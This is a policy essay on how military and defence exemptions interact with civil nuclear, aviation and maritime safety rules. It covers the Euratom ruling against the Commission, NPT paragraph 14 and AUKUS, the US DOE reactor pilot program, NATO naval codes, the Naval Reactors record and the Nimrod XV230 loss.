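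Britain replied that the whole treaty was about civil uses. The defence secretary had repeated this settled position to Parliament in 2001 (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 December 2001 vol 376 c11W*), after the Commission rejected a British court's judgment on the same question.

Leendert Geelhoed, the Advocate General who advised the Court, sided with the Commission. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he thought Britain had broken its obligations both by withholding the data and by refusing to negotiate. Under his approach, governments would have to disclose such data unless doing so would compromise essential national security interests. Armed forces would have had a security exception instead of a complete exclusion, and Britain would have had to explain what was sensitive about the waste from a training reactor, which would have been difficult.

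The Court rejected this advice and dismissed the Commission's case. Its reasoning had two main steps.

The Court began with the preamble, in which the signatories refer to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy. It took these words as evidence that the whole treaty was non-military. This is the weaker step in its reasoning, because a treaty can promote a peaceful industry and still protect people from every source of radiation. Article 37 appears in a chapter on health and safety, although that chapter falls under a title called *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, which gives the Court's reading a little support.

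The Court then compared Euratom with the European Economic Community treaty, which the same states signed on the same day. That treaty lets governments depart from its rules to protect their defence interests, and Euratom has no equivalent clause. The Court concluded that the signatories had left one out because Euratom did not cover military activity. This is a stronger argument, because France was working towards a nuclear bomb in 1957 and would hardly have accepted binding duties for that programme without such a clause.

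Article 84 of the Euratom treaty counts against even this step. It keeps certain defence materials out of Euratom's own inspections, and it would have little purpose if no part of the treaty applied to military uses. The lack of a security exception in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could also be read the opposite way, as meaning that governments cannot exempt themselves on security grounds. A missing exception can mean either that the drafters did not want one or that they thought none was needed.

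Because the treaty had no security exception, armed forces in practice gained more freedom than an exception would have given them. Drafters who want some duties to apply to the military would do better to say so explicitly than to leave the question to a court.

The ruling also mattered for sites far more hazardous than Greenwich. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003) describes a similar case about waste from refitting and refuelling submarines at Devonport. Agence Europe (2004) reported that the Commission had also begun proceedings over the atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield. Both actions relied on the Euratom treaty.

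Later in 2005, Geelhoed advised the Court to dismiss another Commission case against Britain, about what the authorities had told people in Gibraltar about emergency measures when the nuclear submarine HMS *Tireless* was there (Times Higher Education, *Commission's case against UK for failing to tell public about radiological emergency*, 2005). The Court followed his advice in 2006.

According to a second InforMEA summary, the Jason judgment opened a gap in EU safeguards on radioactive waste. The Court suggested a way to close it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Commission could "possibly" ask for the information under another treaty power, but would need the support of member states' ministers.

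### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

The most detailed nuclear carve-out concerns inspection. Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that nobody diverts their nuclear material to weapons, through a system of reports and inspections called safeguards. But the NPT forbids only nuclear explosives, so these countries may have submarine reactors, which are military but not explosive.

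The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee to decide what safeguards agreements under the NPT should contain. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), the committee worked from a note by the agency's Director General that already provided for leaving material in non-peaceful activities outside safeguards. The result was paragraph 14 of the model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

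A country that wants to use paragraph 14 must tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must confirm that it has not promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from it. The country and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. The country must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

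The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, so it cannot refuse on the grounds that a submarine is unnecessary.

Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains that the ban on making weapons applies to all of the country's nuclear material, but the IAEA may be unable to verify that nobody has diverted the material used as naval fuel. This matters most when the fuel is highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, calls the provision a "loop hole" and doubts that navies will help to close it. No navy that uses highly enriched fuel wants to switch to less enriched fuel or let inspectors near its fleet.

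Paragraph 14 suspends "the safeguards provided for in the Agreement", which leaves room for a country and the IAEA to agree on other checks in their place. No country had completed an arrangement under the paragraph when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021, so how much these checks reveal will depend on the first arrangements.

### Australia and the countries behind it

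Under AUKUS, Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. In March 2023 it asked the IAEA to negotiate the arrangement it needs under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14 of the model agreement. The IAEA (2023) said it would send the finished arrangement to its Board "for appropriate action".

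More than three years later, there was still no arrangement. In June 2026, *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, described the talks as continuing, with a further round in Australia that March. The two sides were discussing how to treat the new naval facilities and how to define the area within which inspectors will account for nuclear material. On 10 September 2026, Britain, speaking for all three partners, still referred to the arrangement as one that Australia and the agency had yet to agree (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

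Australia cannot receive the fuel until an Article 14 arrangement is in place. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, the three countries' own agreement, in force since January 2025, bars the transfer of nuclear material and equipment before then. This ban is a stronger incentive to finish the talks than anything in paragraph 14.

The partners say that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. Their case depends partly on Australia receiving the fuel inside complete, welded power units. Nobody could use that fuel in a weapon without chemical processing in facilities that Australia lacks and says it will not seek. Inspectors might therefore learn a good deal without seeing inside a reactor, by checking that the units stay sealed and that no such facilities exist.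 IAEA staff have already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. But the partners have not published the terms under negotiation, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the checks will be enough.

Critics object to the transfer itself. An IAEA-circulated summary of a panel discussion calls AUKUS unprecedented because nuclear-weapon states would be sending weapons-grade uranium in quantity, outside safeguards, to a country without nuclear weapons. The partners answer that the NPT permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and meet the relevant safeguards obligations. They appear to be right about the text, but the critics' concern about precedent does not depend on Australia's intentions, since a less trusted government could later ask for the same terms.

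The two sides also disagree about who should examine the arrangement. China keeps putting the subject on the Board's agenda. The partners say this is politically motivated and interferes with each country's right to negotiate confidentially with the IAEA. They promise that the Board will not be bypassed, but it is unclear whether "appropriate action" would allow the Board to reject what the agency's staff have agreed.

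Other countries are following. Brazil, which has long planned a nuclear submarine, began similar talks in 2022. South Korea announced its own programme in May 2026, and by September it had formally told the IAEA it wanted to start Article 14 consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

South Korea's proposal is easier to defend in one respect, because its fuel would need further enrichment to be practical for a bomb. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the United States has consented to fuel enriched to below 20 percent. Even so, three countries may now use a clause that went unused for half a century.

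### How much nuclear material is outside civil programmes

About 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material was outside civil programmes in 2016, according to *Improving the security of all nuclear materials* (2016), a study for the Swiss government by the research institutes IISS, CNS and VCDNP. Weapons-usable material means highly enriched uranium and plutonium of similar quality. The estimate is now ten years old, and it was approximate even then because many governments do not publish their military stocks.

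Active warheads held 13% of the world total. Another 70% was in reserve weapons, naval and military research fuel, and production sites and stores, or was surplus that governments had not yet eliminated or transferred. Secrecy about warheads therefore cannot justify excluding most of this material. According to the study, material is especially vulnerable once it leaves weapons or naval fuel, because it then moves between facilities with different security rules, and thieves could intercept it on the way.

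The study lists several kinds of security breach: theft, insider threats, armed attacks, break-ins by protesters, drone flights and computer hacking. Two well-known cases show how poor the protection can be. In 1993 a Russian naval officer stole about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel from a shipyard store near Murmansk. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the American weapons programme stores its highly enriched uranium.

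### Stricter custody and fewer parties

Governments' standard reply to such cases is that military material is safer because armed forces guard it. The preamble to the physical protection convention records their understanding that military material "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection".

The 2016 study dismisses this claim as an unsubstantiated "solemn word". The breaches show that military control does not guarantee security, but not that military sites are worse protected than civil ones. The study also includes incidents at civil facilities, and a list of incidents is not enough to work out how often they happen. Armed guards and closed bases may well make military sites safer on average. But soldiers do not guard every "non-civilian" site, and contractors protected Y-12. The governments that claim to have stricter security also control most of the evidence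 for it.

Another defence of the civil limit is that a treaty covering military material would have attracted fewer parties. The physical protection convention gives this some indirect support. The convention has 163 parties, but its 2005 amendment took almost 11 years to get the two-thirds support it required, and NTI counted only 132 parties to the amendment by April 2023. If governments were that slow to accept rules for civil material inside their own borders, they would probably have been even slower to accept rules for bombs and submarines. Some of the delay, however, may have been because parliaments were busy.

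The Early Notification Convention is evidence against a general version of this argument. It covers military reactors, and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states joined it. The duty they accepted, to warn their neighbours about an accident, is much less intrusive than common standards or foreign inspection.

The 2016 study's proposals stay within these political limits. It recommends that governments voluntarily apply the IAEA's civil security guidelines to military material, since the main guidelines expressly allow states to use them for "other purposes". It also suggests peer reviews that don't require access to secret sites. Reviewers could compare how governments vet their staff, or governments could delegate the review to a "trusted agent". Finally, it recommends that nuclear-armed states report on how they protect all their material. The United States had already published some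 of this information, although the physical protection convention did not require it to.

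## When civil projects move under defence authority

Most of the reactors and nuclear material outside the nuclear treaties have been military from the start. But a military exemption can also attract projects that would otherwise be civil, if the exempt route is faster or cheaper. The civil safety rules then cover less activity, even though their wording hasn't changed.

Moving a civil project under defence authority differs from widening an exemption by law, as the EU did for defence uses of chemicals in 2026. Lawmakers must widen an exemption in public, whereas a company can bring its project under an existing one by signing a contract. It also differs from civilians adopting a military product, such as an AI system built for an army, because that product had a military purpose from the start.

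Exclusions based on the user are especially open to this kind of movement, because a private project can become exempt by gaining the right customer or sponsor. The chartered airliner carrying troops is a small example. American nuclear reactor projects since May 2025 are a much larger one, though not purely military, because many of them answer to the Department of Energy (DOE), a civilian department that also makes the country's nuclear weapons.

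### Which American reactors need a licence

A company that wants to sell electricity from a reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency known for its public process. The Department of Energy (DOE) has authorised its own reactors without the NRC since the commission began work in 1975. According to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), these were until recently a handful of reactors on government land that DOE used for research and weapons work.

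Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody needs an NRC licence for a reactor built "under contract with and for the account of" DOE. But a later act gives the NRC authority over reactors built to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. A private company's test reactor can therefore go without an NRC licence only if it is for research and DOE has enough control over it. The Atomic Energy Act separately allows the armed forces, with the president's authorisation, to acquire and use reactors for military purposes without an NRC licence.

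The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14301* (2025) contains the legal argument for putting new commercial designs on the DOE side of this line. The order finds that testing an advanced reactor is research, because the United States has almost none and the purpose of a test is to find out whether the technology works at all. The finding covers only reactors that do not produce commercial electricity.

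The argument is reasonable for a really novel design, but harder to accept when a company plans to sell the design it is testing. DOE (2026) advertises that the test data "will prove invaluable for the companies that seek to commercialize" their reactors. A test can serve both research and commercial purposes, and the statute does not make clear which one counts. The research label also means that the United States has no duty to report on these test reactors to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers only power plants.

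### What the government offered

President Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14299*, on the same day, 23 May 2025. He told the Army to start operating a reactor at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, with the Army as regulator. He also told the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres at DOE sites, or operating in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The power plants serving those data centres would count as defence infrastructure.

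The designation does not by itself remove the need for an NRC licence. Another clause of the order matters more for licensing. It directs the secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors at DOE sites for powering AI infrastructure and other needs. The goal was to have the first one running within 30 months. The order also set aside at least 20 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a commercially scarce fuel that many new designs need. Only private projects that DOE regulates at its own sites can draw on this reserve, so a company that chose NRC licensing would wait longer and have no claim to the fuel.

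The movement of civil activity into defence authority could be most obvious at data centres. A company that trains commercial AI models is a civil business, and a nearby reactor that supplied it would be an ordinary power station. The research argument in Executive Order 14301 would probably not cover a reactor that sold electricity to such a company, so the administration would need another legal basis to exempt it.

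Executive Order 14301 created the Reactor Pilot Program, through which DOE would approve at least three reactors outside its national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. Ten companies joined, with 11 designs in total.

At a meeting with industry in June 2025, a DOE official stressed that the pilot was "not a funding opportunity". Brumfiel reports that DOE was offering quick approval for test reactors, which companies had long wanted. This is fairly good evidence that the exempt route attracted companies because of how they would be regulated, but it does not show that all of them would otherwise have gone to the NRC. DOE says developers needed exceptions to fit new technologies into a licensing process designed for conventional water-cooled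 reactors, and that getting those exceptions took too long. Some of these test reactors might never have been built under NRC rules, in which case the exemption added projects instead of diverting them from the NRC.

The Army's share of the work, the Janus programme, has up to $2.2 billion over five years for more than 20 commercial microreactors (very small reactors) at military sites (Patel, 2026, *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program*). Powering a base is a military use, so these reactors have a better claim to an exemption than a data centre's reactor would. But the designs are commercial, and the law firm Perkins Coie tells clients in *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) that military orders offer a high-margin market for the first units of a design, and that data from those units can then speed up its commercial licensing.

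Executive Order 14299 requires the Army to regulate one reactor but does not specify who will regulate the rest. If the Army regulates them all, the United States will have land-based power reactors that may or may not count as "civil" under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The order directs the secretary of state to advise on international legal requirements, which suggests that its drafters expected such questions.

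### Four reactors by 4 July

Four reactors authorised by DOE reached criticality by the deadline, and a fifth followed a month later.

| Reactor | Company | DOE programme | Place | Critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Reactor Pilot Program | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Reactor Pilot Program | Utah | June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad | Idaho National Laboratory | June |
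| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Reactor Pilot Program | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Reactor Pilot Program | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

DOE has sometimes credited all four of the earlier reactors to the pilot. Nuclear Newswire's *LANL's ZiaCore microreactor reaches criticality* counts more carefully, listing three pilot companies that met the deadline and Deployable Energy, which met it under a separate programme. Either count meets the target of three. However, the order described the pilot as a programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Ward 250 fitted that description by 4 July.

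This was still much faster than usual. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction begins. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to DOE's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026).

The four tests were at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Such a test shows that the fuel and control systems behave as the physics calculations predict. It reveals little about whether the reactor can remove heat safely at full power or after a failure, and most serious accidents involve problems with heat removal. DOE said in *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That is true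 at zero power, but the test did not show that the design is safe at full power. Antares plans to run a successor, Mark-1, at full power in 2027. POWER Magazine reports that Mark-1 will test the effects of temperature and how the core behaves when connected to electricity-generating equipment.

### How DOE reviewed them

DOE reviewed each design in stages, from a preliminary safety analysis to a final one, then carried out a readiness review before start-up. According to DOE (2026), the readiness teams read documents, interviewed staff on site, watched demonstrations and checked that companies had corrected the problems found. Seventeen of the reviewers came from DOE's environmental clean-up office, which does not promote new reactors. But the Office of Nuclear Energy, which ran the pilot, also authorised start-up. For a civil power plant, the Convention on Nuclear Safety would require an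 effective separation between those two functions.

Members of another team helped each company through the process and reported directly to the energy secretary, as Executive Order 14301 required. Brumfiel notes that senior officials might therefore press reviewers to hurry. About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs, and in late 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews, according to Michigan Public (2025).

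DOE also rewrote the rules the reviewers applied. Its internal "orders" cover most aspects of a reactor's operation, and it can change them without public comment. It changed them over the autumn and winter of 2025 and gave the new versions to the companies, but did not publish them. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that DOE had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length.

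Some of the cuts removed duties. Operators no longer had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA that requires them to reduce it below the legal limit when they can. They also no longer had to name an engineer responsible for each critical safety system. One 23-page order replaced seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages. The new orders also required less record-keeping.

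DOE published the rules about a month after Brumfiel's report. It had already approved the preliminary safety analysis for Mark-0 in January, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Antares receives DOE approval for pilot reactor safety analysis* (2026), so the public could not have known at the time what standard the analysis had met.

DOE says it removed repetition and excessive detail, such as fitness tests for security guards, and kept the safety standards. It calls its process "fundamentally similar" to the NRC's on safeguards and security. Part of this defence has independent support. Huff thinks ALARA is worth reconsidering because operators have often applied it too strictly. But she also called the changes to the environmental rules "very clearly a loosening" that the public should have been able to discuss. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, doubted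 that the cuts would save time, because the detailed rules had told contractors how to comply.

The NRC had a limited role. Guidance it signed in December 2025 allows its staff to observe DOE and defence department reviews, ask questions and submit comments (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). The NRC experts on loan apply DOE's requirements. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, if one of them disagrees with a decision, DOE's procedure for technical disputes applies rather than the NRC's. It adds that the same concern may come up again when the company applies for a commercial licence.

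### How test results enter civil licensing

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that connects the exempt route to civil licensing. Without that connection, a company could learn from its test but would still have to prove its design to the NRC from the beginning, so the exemption would have a limited effect on civil safety.

Existing NRC rules require the developer of a new kind of reactor to show that its safety features work, using evidence such as analysis, test programmes and prototypes. The NRC explains that under the final rule, an applicant may also cite information from an earlier authorisation by DOE or the defence department. The applicant must show how that information satisfies NRC requirements and address any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, including in design, site, hazards and safety assumptions.

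Suppose a company has tested a small reactor in the Idaho desert and wants to build a larger, hotter version near a city. If the control rods are the same, it could cite DOE's review of how they work. But it would need new evidence for the hotter core, the local earthquake risk and the people living nearby. NRC chairman Ho Nieh gave similar examples, saying the NRC's review could be stricter than DOE's on natural hazards and on an accident's consequences outside the site. "This is not a shortcut," he told reporters, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026).

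The rule's origins make that assurance less certain. The rule carries out part of a third order from May 2025, in which Trump said the NRC should look only at new risks from commercial use and not revisit risks that DOE or the defence department had already addressed. In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) said it expected not to repeat the two departments' technical reviews where they overlapped with its own, but it could not estimate the savings.

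NIRS (2026), an anti-nuclear group, argued in formal comments with several allies that this would change the safety standard for approving these reactors. The argument was stronger against the proposed rule than against the final one. The proposal presented an earlier authorisation and successful testing as a third way of demonstrating safety, in addition to the existing two. The final rule puts the option in a separate paragraph and requires applicants to show how the earlier authorisation meets the existing requirement. After receiving 136 comments, the NRC also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every applicable rule, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

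On paper, the standard for a civil licence has not changed. An applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements on security and radiation, so DOE's cuts to its own requirements in those areas mainly affect the workers and neighbours of the test reactors. The larger risk to civil licensing is that the NRC will accept a technical finding because DOE accepted it, even though DOE's reviewers had less time and looser rules. DOE's lighter record-keeping requirements could make such findings harder to check.

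The link also gives companies another reason to start on the exempt route. In November the NRC issued voluntary guidance on how its requirements correspond to those of the two departments. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the aim is to help applicants maximise the overlap so that the NRC can reuse more of the departments' reviews. A company could use the guidance to bring its test programme up to NRC standards, which would improve safety, or to settle as many questions as possible with the more lenient reviewer.

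### Real data or a weaker regulator

Supporters of the pilot think that American nuclear safety has suffered because too few reactors have been built. Engineers learn things from a working reactor that they can't learn from calculations, and regulators can ask better questions when they have measurements. One supporter told Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that building was better than another 40 years of talking. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for ClearPath, a clean-energy advocacy group, stress that the programme beat a deadline many people had thought impossible.

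The chief critic is Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He called the race to criticality "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said even a small reactor could have a severe accident. His organisation says the administration created the pilot "to circumvent the more rigorous licensing rules" of the NRC (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*). Lyman does not object to the NRC seeing the data, but he wants it to reach its own conclusions instead of copying those of other agencies.

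The two sides disagree more about who should judge the test data than about the data itself. The NRC could accept every measurement from Idaho and still do its own analysis. That would preserve most of what supporters value learning from the tests but save less time.

The evidence so far suggests that supporters were right about speed and critics were right about independence. Four new reactors started within 14 months of the order, which few experts had expected. But DOE promoted the reactors, rewrote the rules without telling the public, worked to a presidential deadline and approved the results. This made the review less independent than the NRC's, but it doesn't show that the reactors were unsafe. A tiny reactor running at zero power holds little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous, so a lighter review may have been proportionate. A lighter review would be much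 less proportionate for the full-power tests planned for 2027.

Neither side has safety results to support its case yet. We would expect a few brief tests to pass without an accident whether the review was good or bad. The supporters' claim about learning is also still mostly a forecast, because zero-power tests leave out the behaviour that most needs testing. The first commercial applications that rely on the October rule will provide better evidence if the NRC publishes which of DOE's findings it accepted, which it reopened and why. If the NRC never reopened a finding, it would be hard to describe it as independent, particularly since the president has also told it to finish its reviews of new designs within 18 months.

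## Whether exempt militaries are less safe

Some exempt military organisations have excellent safety records, while others with much the same exemptions have lost lives through neglect. Critics of exemptions tend to assume that activity outside the civil rules is more dangerous than activity inside them. These longer military records are more useful evidence on that question than America's new test reactors, which have run too little to settle it.

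### Codes that armed forces write for themselves

Exempt armed forces seldom work without rules. Many follow a parallel military standard, and two of the best known borrow heavily from civil codes.

The first covers military aircraft in Europe. In November 2008, the 26 states then taking part in the European Defence Agency agreed to set up a forum of their military airworthiness authorities, according to Belgian Defence's *BMAR 21* (2022). The forum wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which it modelled on the rules of the EU's civil aviation safety agency, EASA, keeping their names. For example, EMAR 21 is the military version of EASA's Part 21, which covers certifying aircraft and the organisations that design and build them. The aim was to make the rules "as military as necessary but as civil as practicable", according to Aerospace's *Harmonising Military Airworthiness*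 (2015).

Armed forces adopted civil rules that protect their own crews, but the forum did not copy everything. The European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2018) leaves out tighter civil limits on nitrogen oxide emissions, which protect the wider public's air, because the civil amendment that introduced them exempted military aircraft.

The EMARs take effect only when a country writes them into its own rules. Belgium published its first version in 2012, and in 2022 it prepared one to attach to a ministerial decree. The forum also planned a joint European body, but only to coordinate, because national sovereignty ruled out a stronger role. To promote common certification, the European Defence Agency cited interim study results suggesting savings of up to 20% in cost and 50% in programme time. Those savings are good reasons to harmonise, but they don't show that harmonising makes military aircraft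 crash less often.

The second code covers warships, which the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), generally excludes. NATO's *Naval Ship Code* (2017), also known as ANEP-77, explains that navies had no equivalent of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees SOLAS. A team of NATO countries and partners therefore wrote the code, which an association of navies now maintains. NATO's *Naval Ship Code* (2014), an earlier edition, describes the code as benchmarked against IMO conventions. It covers surface ships without nuclear propulsion, and applies only "insofar as the Navies wish it to apply".

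Navies could have applied SOLAS voluntarily instead. But *Naval Ship Code Compliance*, by ABS, a company that checks ships against technical rules, says that SOLAS's detailed requirements are often impractical on a ship designed for combat. For example, a frigate has little room for a cruise ship's enclosed lifeboats, but its crew still needs a way to abandon ship. The Naval Ship Code sets a minimum level of safety that navies can reach by other means.

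### What the law still asks of warships

Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships from the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment. Article 3(3) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, exempts them from the whole treaty. Both articles still require each state to ensure that its exempt ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that do not impair their operations.

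This duty is more definite than due regard in aviation because it refers to an existing civil standard. A navy should at least have a reason for discharging oily water where a merchant ship may not. But the navy decides what would impair its operations, and neither article requires it to report that decision to anyone.

The duty also concerns pollution, not the safety of people on or near the ship. Exemptions from safety rules can affect harbour pilots, who board ships to guide them into port. *How many navy vessels are compliant to SOLAS Ch V Reg23*, an article on a website for pilots, discusses the SOLAS rule on how pilots board and leave ships. It calls several boarding arrangements "non-compliant and dangerous", then finds that the relevant chapter does not bind warships. The international rules for preventing collisions, by contrast, apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships.

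### The American naval reactors

The US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is the strongest case for military self-regulation. It sets and enforces its own safety standards, without an NRC licence. At the end of 2024, it had 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

The best outside evidence about the programme is an investigation by GAO (1991), the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO examined allegations that the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors overexposed workers to radiation, used unsafe reactor designs and disposed of waste improperly. It wrote to more than 4,000 employees of one laboratory and its subcontractors, inviting them to report problems. It also took its own air samples, and its nuclear engineer studied the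 reactor designs.

GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions. It reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports from the training reactors and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. It judged the reactors' safety measures consistent with commercial requirements, and NRC specialists told GAO that the programme tested workers for internal radiation more extensively than most commercial plants did.

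Radiation doses allow a rough comparison with civil industry. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*, report that the average annual dose at these facilities since 1979 was less than a quarter of the average at commercial nuclear plants. Nobody in the programme had received more than 2 rem in a year, whereas 65,180 workers at commercial reactors had. (The federal limit is 5 rem.)

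The programme compiled these figures itself, and the comparison is skewed in its favour. Its sites include research laboratories, and its reactors are smaller than a power station's, so its workers probably have less radioactive equipment to maintain. But the size of its reactors can't explain why the programme adopted the 5-rem annual limit in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal rule. It also still requires its sites to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, the principle that DOE dropped from its orders for the new test reactors.

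Releases into the sea have also been small. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) report in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity was released within 12 miles of shore in each of the past 55 years. They compare this with the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot. Surveys by the EPA and state governments agreed with the Navy's results, although the EPA's most recent reports date from 2005.

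This record covers nuclear safety, not submarine safety in general. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with everyone on board. Mueller and colleagues say that fuel of this type could lie in seawater for centuries without releasing its radioactive contents.

Several features of the programme probably explain its nuclear record. One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and its engineers make all the major technical decisions. Its first director, Admiral Hyman Rickover, stayed for more than 33 years, and two later directors served eight years each, long enough to face the consequences of their decisions. Trainees spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 on a working reactor, then must qualify again on their first ship.

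Inspectors also pursue very small faults. The programme's field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work between January 1988 and December 1990. In one month of 1989, the Idaho site recorded 199 deficiencies in its handling of radiation, nearly all of them minor. Contractors told GAO that they concentrated on minor deficiencies to avoid major ones.

The programme also has its own strong reasons to be careful. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says its equipment has to meet much stricter standards than civil reactor equipment, partly because the crew lives close to the reactor and the equipment must survive battle shock. Its ships also visit more than 150 foreign ports, and a serious accident would probably close many of those ports to them.

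Naval Reactors both develops the Navy's reactors and judges whether they are safe, so it is not an independent regulator in the usual sense. But it has a good deal of independence from the officers who command the ships and want them at sea.

### Contamination in the weapons complex

Like DOE's naval laboratories, its nuclear weapons plants were mostly free of NRC licensing, but their record was much worse. GAO's *Environmental Issues at DOE's Nuclear Defense Facilities* (1986) examined nine sites. At eight, radioactive or hazardous substances in the groundwater exceeded proposed standards. Six had contaminated soil in unexpected places, including some beyond the site boundary, and four did not fully comply with the Clean Water Act. DOE saw a potential threat to public health at only one.

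DOE both produced weapons material and oversaw its own safety, an arrangement that members of Congress had doubted for years. At Representative Patricia Schroeder's request, GAO (1981) had studied whether the NRC or another outside regulator would do better.

Congress chose two narrower reforms that left DOE's weapons work outside NRC licensing. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that investigates the plants and makes recommendations to the energy secretary. The secretary must respond but may reject them, and the board cannot fine anyone. In 1992 the Federal Facility Compliance Act let states and the EPA fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law, as they could already fine companies.

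It is hard to tell how much these reforms achieved, because the Cold War ended at about the same time and much of the production stopped, which would have reduced new contamination anyway. Attitudes inside the complex also took time to change. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) was still examining concerns about safety culture at Savannah River in South Carolina, where DOE had repeatedly delayed restarting the reactors.

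The contrast with the naval programme shows that exemption from NRC licensing does not by itself determine how safe an organisation is. The comparison is imperfect, however, because extracting plutonium from used fuel creates large volumes of liquid waste, while a naval reactor keeps nearly all its radioactive products sealed inside the fuel.

Naval Reactors did less well with ordinary chemical waste. Until 1978, two of its sites in New York buried acids, solvents, oils and paint in landfills, as many civil companies did at the time. GAO found a degreasing solvent at levels above drinking-water standards in the groundwater under a third site, near Pittsburgh, although nobody drank the water. The programme's exceptional care evidently went into the hazards closest to its crews and did not extend to the ground beneath its laboratories.

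### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was burning, and it had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

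The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded, in the summary *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, by fitting the original duct in about 1969, a second one in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. He thought a duct rupture on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

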